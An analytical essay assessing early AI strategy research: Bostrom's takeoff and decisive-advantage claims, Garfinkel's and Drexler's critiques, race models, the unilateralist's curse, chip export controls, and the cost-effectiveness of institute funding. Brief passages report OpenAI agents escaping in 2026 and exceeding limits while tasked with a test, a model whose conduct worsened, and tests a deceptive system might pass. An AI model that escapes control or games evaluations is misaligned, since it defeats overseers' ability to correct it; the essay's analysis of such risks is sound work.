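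Bostrom thought an AI that reached human level might then improve suddenly, partly by reading the internet and adding hardware. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Katja Grace asked why developers would not do both earlier if they were so useful. Companies later did both with language models that were still well below human level at most tasks. Much of the improvement that Bostrom thought might come suddenly therefore came gradually.

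A jump could still come from AI that does AI research. Grace used Google to illustrate how large the AI's contribution would have to be. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of their working time. Google's next improvements then come only about 0.05% faster. The feedback becomes powerful only if a company's own products do most of the work of improving those products.

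Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, a far larger contribution than a search engine makes. But if writing code were half the work of AI research, doing it instantly would only double the speed of research, because running experiments and deciding what to try would take as long as before. Automating those tasks too could bring the rapid growth Bostrom described, so his claim remains open.

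He also thought that a fast enough jump could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for "complete world domination". In a guest contribution to Grace's notes, Paul Christiano replied that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same reasoning, a company that spends $100 billion would need only a 100-fold gain. The growth of AI companies counts against the small-team forecast but makes a decisive advantage slightly less far-fetched, although the leader's rivals have grown too.

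AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that progress need not be sudden for someone to gain a decisive advantage. It also describes a common objection, that no project can innovate more than everyone else combined and that rivals will copy the leader or form a coalition against it. The short leads of recent years fit this objection well.

People now apply the idea to countries as well as projects. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that advocates of racing seldom use Bostrom's term, but that Amodei has written of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies. This version requires only that some states keep a lasting lead over others, rather than that one project outgrow the whole world.

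### Garfinkel's critique

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's own institute, examined the older arguments in a long interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020). Garfinkel says in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he recorded it about a year earlier, before GPT-3.

Garfinkel objected that the classic case for catastrophe relies on a "brain in a box", a very capable system that appears in a world with nothing much like it. If AI improves gradually, people will see milder failures first and can learn from them. He also doubted that developers would create a powerful mind and only then have to give it the right goals, because in machine learning the same training shapes both what a system can do and what it tends to do. Even if most imaginable goals would be disastrous, that is weak evidence about which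 goals engineers are likely to produce. Garfinkel still thought the risk deserved attention, but he found the arguments weaker than their influence suggested.

Events in 2026 support his point about early warnings. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July were far from able to take over the world, and the company had time to respond. But agents escaped again by September, which shows that gradual progress gives developers a chance to correct a problem but doesn't ensure that they will.

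Garfinkel's point about training has a more mixed record. The same training process improved GPT-6.1 Astra's abilities and worsened its conduct. OpenAI noticed this and withheld the model, which is how his gradual scenario is supposed to work. But noticing such problems depends on tests that a more deceptive system might pass.

### Drexler's alternative

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler pointed out that AI research consists of tasks that people do. If AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can gradually automate these too, and so speed up its own development. The improvement would happen across many tools, teams and companies, without any program having to rewrite itself.

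Drexler expected AI development to produce a wide range of services. His example was a translation system, which might need superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry but would use it only to translate. He argued that such services could cover every useful task, so general-purpose agents would add "no unique and substantial value". He did not think this made AI safe, since services could help criminals or make dangerous agents easier to build.

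Much of this describes 2026 well. Companies rent out AI as a service and use it to speed up their own research. However, Drexler emphasised combinations of more specialised systems, whereas one general model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions. Companies also compete to sell agents that work for long periods with little supervision. Drexler's scheme allows for agents that carry out assigned tasks, so their popularity does not refute it. But OpenAI's escaped agents did not keep their actions within limits, even though their only task was the limited one of scoring well on a test.

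Drexler wrote after the 2018 cut-off and had seen several years of deep learning. He was right about how AI research would speed up, but less reliable about the form the resulting systems would take.

### Was faster hardware undesirable?

Bostrom wanted slower progress in computer hardware partly because faster computers might let people build AI "without really knowing much about what you're doing". That worry has held up well because developers have given AI systems many new abilities by training larger networks, and they cannot fully explain how those networks work.

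*Superintelligence 27* adds two reasons. Spare hardware could make an intelligence explosion faster, since an AI could immediately spread to many more machines. Cheap hardware could also help small projects compete, and Bostrom expected these to be less careful. The opposite happened with small projects. Developers' demand for chips grew much faster than chips got cheaper, and AI became concentrated in a few rich companies, which also left governments with fewer developers to watch.

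Nobody can say whether slower chips would have made AI safer overall. Grace's notes also include a doubt about Bostrom's suggestion that society already had enough hardware for most of the uses that help people communicate and think, since people in the 1800s probably thought that they had enough machines, too.

The hardware claim is considered to have held up mainly because people now remember the part about influence over AI and forget the advice. Bostrom was discussing whether governments should slow hardware progress for everyone, and the answer is as uncertain now as it was in 2014.

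### Incentives or technology?

These claims may have survived because they concern incentives, the number of people who can act, and physical production, while the claims that failed concern how engineers would build AI. Two companies that both want to be first have a reason to hurry whether they are building a seed AI, an emulation or a language model. More independent developers also make a reckless release more likely with any of these technologies. Researchers could therefore predict these effects correctly even if they were wrong about which technology developers would build.

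The eight decided claims in the table weakly support this. Four of them (long leads, state control, protective technologies and rivalry) are mainly about incentives or the order of events. Two of these held up and two changed. The other four (cognitive enhancement, the need for control research, the likeliest route and the size of the project) depend more on technical or biological facts. Two of these held up and two failed. The support is weak because two failures placed at random among the eight claims would both land in the second group about one time in five.

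Computing hardware fits the explanation less well than it seems to, because a claim about physical production can depend heavily on a technical guess. The few expensive chip factories that Branwen described matter for AI only because deep learning, unlike Yudkowsky's seed AI, turned out to need so many chips.

Forecasts about incentives can also fail, as Altman's about government spending and Tomasik's about confiscation have so far. Both correctly saw that states would have reasons to want control, but they underestimated how much companies would invest and how much governments could get from those companies without taking them over. Someone with an incentive to act may not do so if others act first or if there is an easier way to get the same thing.

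### Were the survivors too vague to fail?

A less flattering explanation is that almost any outcome would have fitted the claims, since advice is hard to prove wrong when it doesn't tell anyone what to do. Brundage extended his complaint about differential technological development to Bostrom's advice on collaboration. He wanted to know how competing companies could be persuaded to invest in each other and how engineers could be made more conscious of safety, and found no answers in the book.

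Vague claims are also easy to confirm. In 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the US National Security Agency, to its board. Quillette's essay calls this consistent with Bostrom's prediction that intelligence agencies would take an interest in leading projects. But Bostrom predicted that agencies would watch companies, which is quite different from a company hiring a retired general.

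For two of the six claims, the vaguer version has held up better than the precise one. Governments have become involved in AI but have not promptly nationalised any of it. Hardware has become a way to influence AI development, but the case for slowing hardware progress remains unproven. Someone who remembers only the vaguer versions will overestimate how much Bostrom foresaw.

But vagueness cannot explain all the successes. Branwen's argument about chip factories and Bostrom's warning about espionage were specific enough to be proven wrong. Vagueness did not guarantee success either. Bostrom hedged heavily about small projects and put a question mark beside brain emulation, yet the first idea has held up poorly and the second has become largely irrelevant.

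## Whether the insights were new or borrowed

Much of what Bostrom and his colleagues wrote about AI strategy had already appeared elsewhere, often in work on nuclear weapons, oil auctions or nanotechnology. They could still have contributed a new idea, made a known idea precise enough to calculate with, or applied a known idea to AI before others did. These contributions differ in value, because a new idea might have stayed undiscovered for decades without its author, while someone who applies a known idea is only ahead until the next person thinks to do the same.

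### What Drexler had already written

The closest precursor is K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book about nanotechnology that also covers AI. Drexler expected people to build machines that assemble things atom by atom, and he feared that some of these machines would copy themselves out of control. He thought dangerous replicators would be much simpler to design than defences against them, so he expected a period of danger. His solution was the "active shield", an automatic defence that works like an immune system. He opposed a general halt to research, because others would carry on, and wanted "selective, intelligently targeted delay" until defences were ready.

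This is the idea of differential technological development without the name, 16 years before Bostrom's paper. Bostrom's case for early superintelligence also has a parallel in the book. Drexler thought that automated engineers working a million times as fast as people could do a million years' work on shields in one year.

Bostrom was open about his debt to Drexler. He cited him, used the term "active shield", and presented an earlier version of his paper in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to develop the ideas in his book. Nielsen credits Bostrom with the idea's name but "of course not the concept". Sandberg finds a much older example in ancient China, where followers of the philosopher Mo Zi spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make conquest impractical.

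The Foresight Institute published safety guidelines for nanotechnology on 14 June 2000, announcing them in *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology*. The institute wanted any restrictions on misuse to leave responsible people free to develop defences, though it did not ask for defences to come first. The guidelines also contain a version of Bostrom's argument about imperfect bans, which is that even if a ban were 99.99% effective, the remaining 0.01% would develop the technology anyway. They allow open access to most products of nanotechnology but reserve the means of making them for developers who accept the rules. AI companies now do something similar when they sell access to a model but keep its weights.

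Bostrom also drew on Mark Gubrud, whose 1997 paper for a Foresight Institute conference analysed nanotechnology and "artificial general intelligence" as military problems. Gubrud criticised unilateral "peace through strength" and concluded that the world would eventually need "an integrated international security system". In 2002 Bostrom recommended a gradual move from "unilateral strength" to "an integrated international security system", and he thanked Gubrud in the acknowledgements.

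This claim was a known idea that Bostrom made broader and somewhat more precise. He turned Drexler's plan for nanotechnology into a general rule, named it, and asked which of two dangerous technologies should arrive first.

### Racing before AI

Drexler wanted the democracies to keep a comfortable lead in both nanotechnology and AI so that they could be careful. He warned that "if we felt we might lose the race, we might well panic", which is the main argument of the 2013 race model. In 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that automation gives such a competitive advantage that anyone who bans it only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

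Mathematical models of races are older still. Between the world wars Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, described arms races with equations of this form:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here x and y are the armaments of two countries, k measures how strongly one country reacts to the other, a measures how much the cost of arms holds it back, and g is its grievance against the other. If both countries have the same k and a, and k is larger than a, an arms race that has begun grows without limit. From 1979, economists including Glenn Loury, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz modelled companies competing to make the same invention first. They studied how the number of rivals affects what each company spends and how soon the invention arrives.

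The patent-race models leave out the risk of a disaster that would harm every competitor. A company in a patent race pays for extra speed out of its own budget, whereas a team in the 2013 model gains speed by taking a risk that its rivals share. Drew Fudenberg, who had worked on patent races in 1983, returned to the subject in 2026 with AI in mind. Fudenberg and Koh say this shared danger distinguishes their model from the older ones, and they credit the 2013 paper with showing how the wish to finish first can lead developers to sacrifice safety.

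Armstrong and colleagues cited none of the economic literature; their seven references are about advanced AI and information hazards. They may have worked out the model from scratch or thought the background too familiar to mention. They made a known idea precise, applied it to AI, and made a modest addition, the shared disaster. Their most original result, that knowing more can increase the danger, is also the one later modellers have had to qualify most.

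### The winner's curse in reverse

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the winner's curse in 1971 to explain why companies had earned so little from offshore oil leases. They advised companies to bid more cautiously when they faced more rivals. The principle of conformity is much the same advice for people who act for the common good, and Bostrom and colleagues called their own discovery "a moral analogue of the winner's curse".

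Bostrom and colleagues also described their result, in which a larger group does worse, as the reverse side of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Condorcet showed that if people judge independently and are right more often than not, a large group voting by majority is very likely to be right.

Others had already worried that a single actor might decide for the whole world. The working paper gives the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. It cites a 2008 article on geoengineering by the political scientist David Victor, who imagined a rich individual doing it without anyone's permission. In 2012, when the Oxford group was already working on the curse, the economist Martin Weitzman independently described geoengineering as a "free driver" problem, in which cooling is so cheap that the country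 that wants the most of it sets the temperature for everyone else.

The countries in Weitzman's model disagree because they want different climates. Sharing evidence cannot settle that conflict of interest, although it can correct a country's mistake about the common good, so the two kinds of disagreement need different remedies.

Of the six claims, the curse has the best case for being new, although its inventors built it from familiar ideas. It was applied to AI fairly late, however. The 2013 working paper has no example involving AI, and Armstrong connected the curse to future AI in his 2016 response.

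### Atomic secrets and atomic spies

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that splitting uranium might start a chain reaction, and he asked colleagues in the United States and France not to publish measurements that Germany could use. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway that spring, and the Americans then saw little point in holding back. One group's decision settled the matter for all of them, as the curse predicts, though that group also wanted to be first.

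Secrecy worked better in 1940, once much of Europe was at war. American physicists and journal editors agreed to withhold papers on uranium, and Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists measured graphite incorrectly and relied on heavy water, which was much scarcer. It is uncertain how much Fermi's paper would have helped them.

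Despite the Manhattan Project's secrecy, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on it, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design. Anyone who compared AI with nuclear weapons therefore had a famous example of theft to draw on.

Drexler made the comparison for nanotechnology: he thought it would be easy to make assemblers safe but harder to stop people from stealing them, because preventing theft was "a game played against intelligent opponents". He suggested giving everyone limited versions that could not be reprogrammed, so that fewer people would have a reason to steal the full version or build their own. The Foresight guidelines likewise recommended that developers adopt "systematic security measures" against leaks.

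Bostrom's 2014 warning about the theft of AI projects was a small extension of a known idea. Google, one of the companies most likely to build advanced AI, had announced in January 2010 that attackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property. Yudkowsky's four grades of security were more original, but he kept them private until 2022.

### Controlling computers

The available precedents conflicted on hardware. Drexler pointed out in 1986 that nuclear weapons require rare isotopes and large installations, which inspectors can look for. Bostrom drew the same contrast in 2002, so the general rule about large factories was not original to him. But Drexler thought the contrast showed that AI could not be controlled, because AI software would be "intangible" and nobody could ever be sure that "some hacker in a basement" was not about to make a breakthrough.

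Governments, however, had been controlling computer exports for decades. From about 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on exports to communist countries, and these came to include computers. By the 1990s American officials were using a computer's theoretical operations per second to decide whether an exporter needed a licence. They had to keep raising the licensing threshold as ordinary machines passed it. They were mainly worried about weapons design and codebreaking, not about intelligent machines.

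The history of nuclear weapons supported Branwen and Berglas. Sandberg notes that governments failed to keep the general principles of the bomb secret but could restrict the materials, processes and key components. Branwen and Berglas saw that a similar approach might work for machine intelligence if it needed enough computing power. They were applying a known policy to a new subject, but first they had to stop thinking of AI as software independent of physical hardware. Of the mainly borrowed claims, theirs probably required the most judgement.

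### States and the Manhattan Project

The expectation that states would become central is the least original of the six. The US Army took charge of atomic bomb research in 1942, and a 1946 law gave the government ownership of the materials needed for a bomb. The early writers openly used this history as their model when they discussed an "AI Manhattan Project".

Drexler had again made the argument first. He wrote in 1986 that states would "no doubt play a dominant role" in developing AI. He expected that AI systems able to build better ones could bring an explosion of capability, and that a country might be fatally behind after a single day. Shulman and Armstrong's 2011 argument has the same parts, plus a rough calculation of how large a lead and speed-up would be enough to overcome nuclear deterrence.

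Governments were funding AI on a large scale before these claims were made. Japan launched its Fifth Generation computer programme in 1982, and the US Defense Department began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response. Both governments already treated AI as a matter of national power, though neither expected superintelligence.

### How long was the lead?

The table compares the early researchers' first clear statement about AI with the earliest comparable work from outside their circle. The dates are approximate, and similar earlier arguments may have gone unnoticed.

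| Claim | Early statement about AI | Comparable outside work | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | Bostrom, 2002 | US contest for software that repairs flaws automatically, announced in 2013 | About 11 years |
| Races | The 2013 model | *To regulate or not*, 2019 | About 6 years |
| Release | Armstrong, 2016 | None that is clearly independent | Unknown |
| Security | Bostrom, 2014 | Research on copying AI models by querying them, 2016 | 2 years |
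| Computing hardware | Branwen, 2012 | US pressure to restrict sales of ASML's machines to China, 2018 | About 6 years |
| States | Shulman, 2009 | State AI programmes in Japan and the US, 1982–83 | None |

Some of these matches are loose. The organisers of the 2013 contest wanted computers to find and fix security flaws faster than people could. That is a defensive use of AI, but it did not require a theory about the order in which technologies arrive. The pressure over ASML's machines, which Nielsen dates to 2018, concerned China's chip industry as a whole. The hardware lead would shrink to three years if the US government's 2015 decision to stop Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer counts, and grow to ten if only the AI-specific rules of 2022 count. The lead on states would be eight years if measured against China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI.

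The work on copying models is the clearest case of independent discovery. In 2016 the computer scientist Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that a customer could reconstruct some commercial machine-learning models by sending them many queries, a technique closely related to distillation. Outsiders had found a part of the problem that Bostrom had missed, within two years of his warning.

Most later writers on AI knew the early work, so it is hard to tell whether they would have reached the same conclusions without it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites both the 2013 model and Bostrom's openness paper. Fudenberg and Koh thank Allan Dafoe, who set up the Oxford programme on AI governance. In 2017 Harvard's Belfer Center compared AI with nuclear weapons in a study for an American intelligence research agency, but the agency's director, Jason Matheny, had worked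 at Bostrom's institute.

The answer also depends on whether Drexler counts as an outsider. He later became a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, according to EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*. If he belongs to the community, it was discussing the order of technologies, races and state power in 1986, and its leads on the first two are much longer. Otherwise, an outsider reached all three conclusions before Bostrom published anything on them.

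### Is being early enough?

One view is that the contribution was to apply common knowledge to a neglected subject. Economists had the tools to model an AI race by about 1980, but Fudenberg did not publish on AI races until 43 years after his work on patent races. The race model looks like one of Sandberg's "sleeping beauties", his name for inventions that no one develops for a long time. Ideas about the order in which to develop technologies also spread slowly. When Sandbrink and colleagues announced their 2022 preprint on differential technology development, they wrote that people had discussed the idea widely, but "within a limited community".

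On this view, choosing which common knowledge to apply also took skill. An analyst in 2012 could have borrowed either Drexler's conclusion that nobody can inspect software or the export officials' assumption that powerful computers are worth controlling, and the two led to opposite policies.

The other view is that competent analysts said little about AI because it did not yet matter, and would have made the same claims once it did. Security researchers were copying commercial models soon after companies began selling access to them. Export officials already had the laws, the licensing staff and decades of practice. Weitzman and the Oxford group arrived at similar problems at almost the same time, which suggests that someone else might soon have described the unilateralist's curse.

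People who hold this view can also object that counting how many years early a paper was exaggerates its value. Suppose officials first need an argument about chips in 2018, and a competent analyst would take a year to work it out. An essay from 2012 is six years early but saves them only one year, and only if they know it exists. The essay is worth more if the officials have to decide within three months, or if their analyst would have assumed that AI is just software and reached the wrong answer.

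The sceptical view is more convincing on theft and state involvement, where the precedents were famous and outsiders acted on them without much help. The early researchers have a stronger claim to credit on races and release. Economists had studied patent races and the winner's curse since the 1970s, but little suggests they would have applied either to AI before it became a large industry.

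## What the early research changed and what it cost

A strategic claim can be correct and original without changing any decision. The people in charge may never hear of it, may already agree with it, or may make the choice it supports for unrelated reasons. Branwen's 2012 essay identified chip factories as a point of control ten years before the US government used them as one, but there is no public sign that the officials responsible had read it.

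Evidence of influence is easy to overrate. A government paper may cite earlier research, but officials sometimes look for citations after they have decided. Researchers may move into jobs where they can make decisions, but those decisions may draw on other things they have learned. Participants may say where they got an idea, but people tend to remember their own side's contribution best. Evidence that research influenced a decision can reasonably count as strong if documents or participants connect the steps between them, moderate if people who knew the research held the right posts but nobody has shown that they used it, and weak if the decision merely resembles the research and came later.

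### From Oxford to the chip controls

The best candidate for a change the early research made involves Jason Matheny, the former head of an American intelligence research agency, whom Sandberg counts among the Future of Humanity Institute's alumni. According to the U.S. Congress's *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), he was also the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that opened at Georgetown University in Washington in 2019.

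Open Philanthropy funded CSET's launch with $55 million over five years. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the funder explains that Matheny broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good, and that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Helen Toner, another founder, had worked with the Oxford programme on AI governance. Others had worked for the CIA, the Department of Homeland Security or the Pentagon, so Oxford was only one source of CSET's ideas.

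In September 2020 Matheny urged Congress to adopt export controls on semiconductor manufacturing together with allies. He then joined the Biden White House, where he held three posts at once, according to The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech, National Security and China* (2024). Together, the posts covered technology policy for both the National Security Council and the president's science office.

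Chivvis (2026), in a history of Biden's China policy for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that institutes such as CSET had been preparing proposals for chip controls since the Trump years, and that many of Biden's technology advisers had developed their thinking there. Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, was the council's senior director for technology. He and Chris McGuire, who came from a national commission on AI on which Matheny had served, led the search for chokepoints in the chip supply chain and for legal ways to use them. The council's technology staff settled on an approach by the summer of 2021 and had a plan ready by the end of that year.

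CSET's research also helped supporters of controls answer opponents inside the government. Treasury officials expected China to catch up whatever the United States did, and wanted to keep it dependent on American technology for longer. CSET and the commission had found that China would struggle to replace foreign chips because it lacked the expertise to build chipmaking machines. Biden sided with the supporters of controls.

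The link from CSET to the chip controls is therefore strong. The link from the Oxford institute to CSET is moderate, since it depends on a few people and a shared outlook, and it is weak for the early claim about hardware. Matheny had joined the intelligence agency in 2009, before Branwen's essay or *Superintelligence* appeared. In an interview with Mallaby (2026), *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, McGuire traces the officials' reasoning to a more recent source, scaling laws. These describe how AI models improve predictably as developers use more computing power, which AI companies established for language models around 2020.

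### Security commitments and staged release

Security research has clearly influenced the commitments of at least one developer, Google DeepMind, which adopted RAND's security levels. But the link from the early warnings to RAND's 2024 report is weak, since Bostrom wrote little about defence and Yudkowsky kept his grades private until 2022. Matheny became RAND's president in July 2022, which shows how small this circle is, but not that anyone at RAND drew on the Oxford work. Google's own experience of theft also gave it reason to worry.

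The evidence on staged release is somewhat better. In 2017 the Oxford institute held a workshop on malicious uses of AI, which led to a report in 2018. Its co-authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who were both then at OpenAI. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because it feared malicious use. This is moderate evidence that the workshop influenced the GPT-2 decision.

The 2016 papers on the unilateralist's curse and on openness have a weaker link to later practice. OpenAI's stated concern when it staged the release of GPT-2's weights was misuse, while Bostrom's main worry about openness was a close race between AI developers. OpenAI also stopped staging the release of weights after GPT-2. Sandberg adds that institute researchers helped other organisations with their policies on harmful information, but he names neither the organisations nor any decision that changed,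 so outsiders cannot check how much this help mattered.

### What would have happened anyway

Even a strong route from research to a decision shows only that people used the research, and they might have made the same decision without it. The chip controls had several other causes. In 2020 the Trump administration used a claim of authority over any chip made with American technology to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC. McGuire says Biden's officials extended this method from Huawei to all of China. The Pentagon was also worried that China's armed forces were catching up. One official told Chivvis that China's military exercises in response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 "enabled us to pull the trigger".

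Some kind of chip control was therefore likely eventually, but CSET may have affected the timing. The government issued the rules less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Mallaby points out that few people outside the AI companies believed in scaling laws at that time, and credits the officials with foresight. After ChatGPT's release, officials would have had little need for a think tank to convince them that AI mattered.

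The administration took more than a year and a half to produce the controls, including most of 2022 spent debating a plan that was already written. If, without CSET, work had begun in January 2023 and moved at the same speed, the rules would have appeared in the second half of 2024, about two years later than they did. If excitement over ChatGPT had sped up the work, the delay might have been only six months.

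Barnett argues more generally, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, that society would respond strongly to AI without any effort from effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of the money and staff for this work. He thinks governments regulate most technologies too heavily and sees no strong reason to expect AI to be different. If he is right, research that leads to more regulation may do harm. Europe's binding rules support his view, but the mostly voluntary oversight in the United States does not.

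### Did the early writing do harm?

Critics accuse the early researchers of helping to create the danger they warned about. On this view, *Superintelligence* and similar writing persuaded ambitious people that advanced AI was possible and enormously important, and some of them then set out to build it.

There is some evidence that the book drew people into building AI. Ough reports that Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. Elon Musk praised it in public and later gave money to the Oxford institute. Both helped to found OpenAI the year after the book came out. Their praise shows that they took the book seriously before founding OpenAI, but not that they would have stayed out of AI without it. The book cannot explain the founding of DeepMind, which is several years older than the book.

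Altman gave more direct testimony in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took its goal seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about a prominent critic, but he was in a position to know what led to OpenAI's founding.

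The early researchers' defenders can reply that somebody would have built large models soon anyway, since Google, Facebook and others were already investing heavily in neural networks, and that founders who had read about the risks were likely to be more careful than whoever would have taken their place. Both replies are plausible, but the first also raises doubts about the research's benefits, because if companies would have built the same AI without *Superintelligence*, governments might also have passed the same rules without CSET.

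One fair reason to treat the two cases differently is that one extra person probably makes more difference in a small field than in a large one. By 2014, thousands of engineers and investors were already working on AI, while very few people were working on its risks or on chip policy. But this argument is weaker for founders, because a few companies have had a large influence on the industry's pace.

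A second accusation is that this research encouraged belief in a race with China. In 2019 Open Philanthropy warned that the "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make accidents and arms races much more likely. It hoped CSET would help policymakers understand these dangers better. Yet according to Chivvis, Biden's officials thought chip controls were essential to winning the race to human-level AI. They also dropped the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead and tried to make the American lead as large as possible. The controls, Pelosi's visit and the Russian invasion of Ukraine then helped push relations with China into a crisis.

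Chhabra replies that China had been waging a "tech war" for decades and that the United States was finally pushing back. He has a stake in the argument, since he helped design the policy and was head of national security policy at Anthropic when Schneider interviewed him about why the United States should stay ahead, in *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. The Oxford institute also published work that pointed the other way. In 2018 its researcher Jeffrey Ding wrote a report on China's AI abilities that, in Sandberg's words, debunked "several widespread misconceptions" about the competition.

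The accusation about the race is harder to dismiss than the one about founders. If this circle gets credit for the chip controls, it also bears some responsibility for their aim, which was very different from Bostrom's hope for slower hardware progress everywhere.

### What the institute cost

Sandberg lists the institute's main sources of income:

| Source | Period or year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
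| Oxford's Martin School, initial funding | 2006–12 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–14 | £1.2 million |
| A private donor to that programme | 2012–14 | £225,000 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–16 | £0.9 million |
| Other private donors | Before 2016 | £760,000 |
| Future of Life Institute grants | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | Not stated | €2 million |
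| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

The first five rows add up to about £4.4 million, or £400,000 a year from 2006 to 2016. Adding the next three rows brings the total to roughly $13 million (at $1.50 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro), which is a fair estimate of what the institute received before 2018.

Much of this money paid for research on human enhancement, insurance models and decision-making under uncertainty rather than AI strategy, and some of it was probably left over after 2017. But the total leaves out a European grant for the enhancement research, the whole budget of MIRI in Berkeley, and the time of people such as Hanson, whose salary came from another university. It also doesn't count overwork. Bostrom recalls that one administrator, Tanya Singh, worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks.

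By the time the institute had around 40 staff, shortly before the pandemic, money was no longer its main constraint. Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent because the philosophy faculty had limited capacity to process appointments and later froze hiring. Staff invented a joke unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to access one small grant that the funder and the university had already approved.

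Sandberg thinks the institute succeeded because it chose topics before they were fashionable and stayed with them for years. He concludes that long-term funding with few conditions is worth more than a large sum. He acknowledges that outside associates often did most of the work of building the new fields. The failures he lists are all administrative. He says the institute neglected university politics, misjudged how its messages would sound to other departments, and did not reorganise well as it grew. He does not discuss whether its ideas encouraged anyone to build dangerous AI or to race, so his report is much better evidence about how the institute worked than about whether it did good.

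### When does such research pay?

Suppose that research costs C and has probability p of bringing a good policy forward by t months. On average it gains p × t months, so it pays for itself if each month is worth at least C/(pt). For example, if the research costs $30 million and has a 10% chance of gaining 12 months, it gains 1.2 months on average, and each month has to be worth at least $25 million.

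Some of these numbers are on record for the chip controls. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million in 2019 and another $8 million in January 2021. Adding the $13 million for the Oxford institute brings the total to $76 million. (By CSET's account, its total funding later passed $100 million, but most of the third grant was for work after the controls.) The estimates above put t between six and 24 months. The values of p are guesses, with higher values for stronger routes.

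| Research counted | Cost | Chance it mattered | Months gained | Value needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | $30 million | 10% | 12 | $25 million |
| Institute and CSET, generous | $76 million | 50% | 24 | $6 million |
| Institute and CSET, cautious | $76 million | 10% | 6 | $127 million |
| Institute alone | $13 million | 1% | 6 | $217 million |

A low budget alone doesn't make research cost-effective. The institute was much cheaper than CSET, but on these guesses its link to the policy is so weak that its work on its own has to meet a far higher standard.

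Nobody has measured what a month of chip controls is worth. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, called the timing critical and thought the administration had got it right, but that doesn't give a dollar value. For a rough comparison, Congress provided $52.7 billion in August 2022, mainly to subsidise American chip factories, and even $217 million is only about 0.4% of that. A government willing to spend so much on its position in chips would probably think a month of controls worth the price.

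But that is the value to one government in a contest with another. If the controls made a dangerous race worse, then bringing them forward did harm, and the research was not worth funding at any budget. To include this possibility in the $30 million example, suppose there is also a 5% chance that the research brings forward by 12 months a policy that does as much harm each month as the good policy does good. The average gain falls from 1.2 months to 0.6, and the value needed to justify the research rises to $50 million a month. If the chance of harm is 10%, the same as the chance of benefit, the average gain is zero and no spending on the research is justified. People who disagree about whether the controls were wise will disagree about the returns to the research, even if they accept every figure in the table.

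### The next researcher

Even if the early research had good returns, one more researcher today might not be a good investment. Suppose ten researchers together bring a policy forward by 12 months, and an eleventh brings it forward by another week. The first ten gained an average of more than a month each, so a funder who expected the same from the eleventh would expect far too much. At the institute itself, for example, the early years cost about £400,000 each, while much of the largest grant bought nothing.

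The value was also spread unevenly, which averages don't show. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, but people discussing AI strategy now would cite very few of them. It offered only about 30% of its recruits a further contract. Sandberg argues that in many fields the best option is worth several times as much as the second best. If that is true of research, a funder who copies the institute's budget but misses its best few ideas will get only a small part of the benefit.

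Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy and led its funding of AI governance, said in 2021 that he had struggled since about 2015 to find enough grants with high returns. He estimated that only a few thousand people in the world put the long-term future first, and that few of them had the right skills and interests for this work. More importantly, nobody knew which goals to pursue. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing this with experienced colleagues, and they could not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, though perhaps only because more people had joined the discussion.

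Muehlhauser also listed the research since 2015 that he had found especially informative. The list included CSET's studies of the chip supply chain, work on when advanced AI might arrive, and Hanson's *The Age of Em*, whose central forecast has since fared badly. It did not include the 2016 papers on openness and the unilateralist's curse. This is one person's list, but he was among the readers most likely to act on such work.

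He warned that several people, including himself, had tried to work out better goals without clearly succeeding. He advised most newcomers to build skills and credibility in government or at AI companies instead, so they could help during a "crunch time", when the most important decisions about AI might be made. He guessed that if this period came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060.

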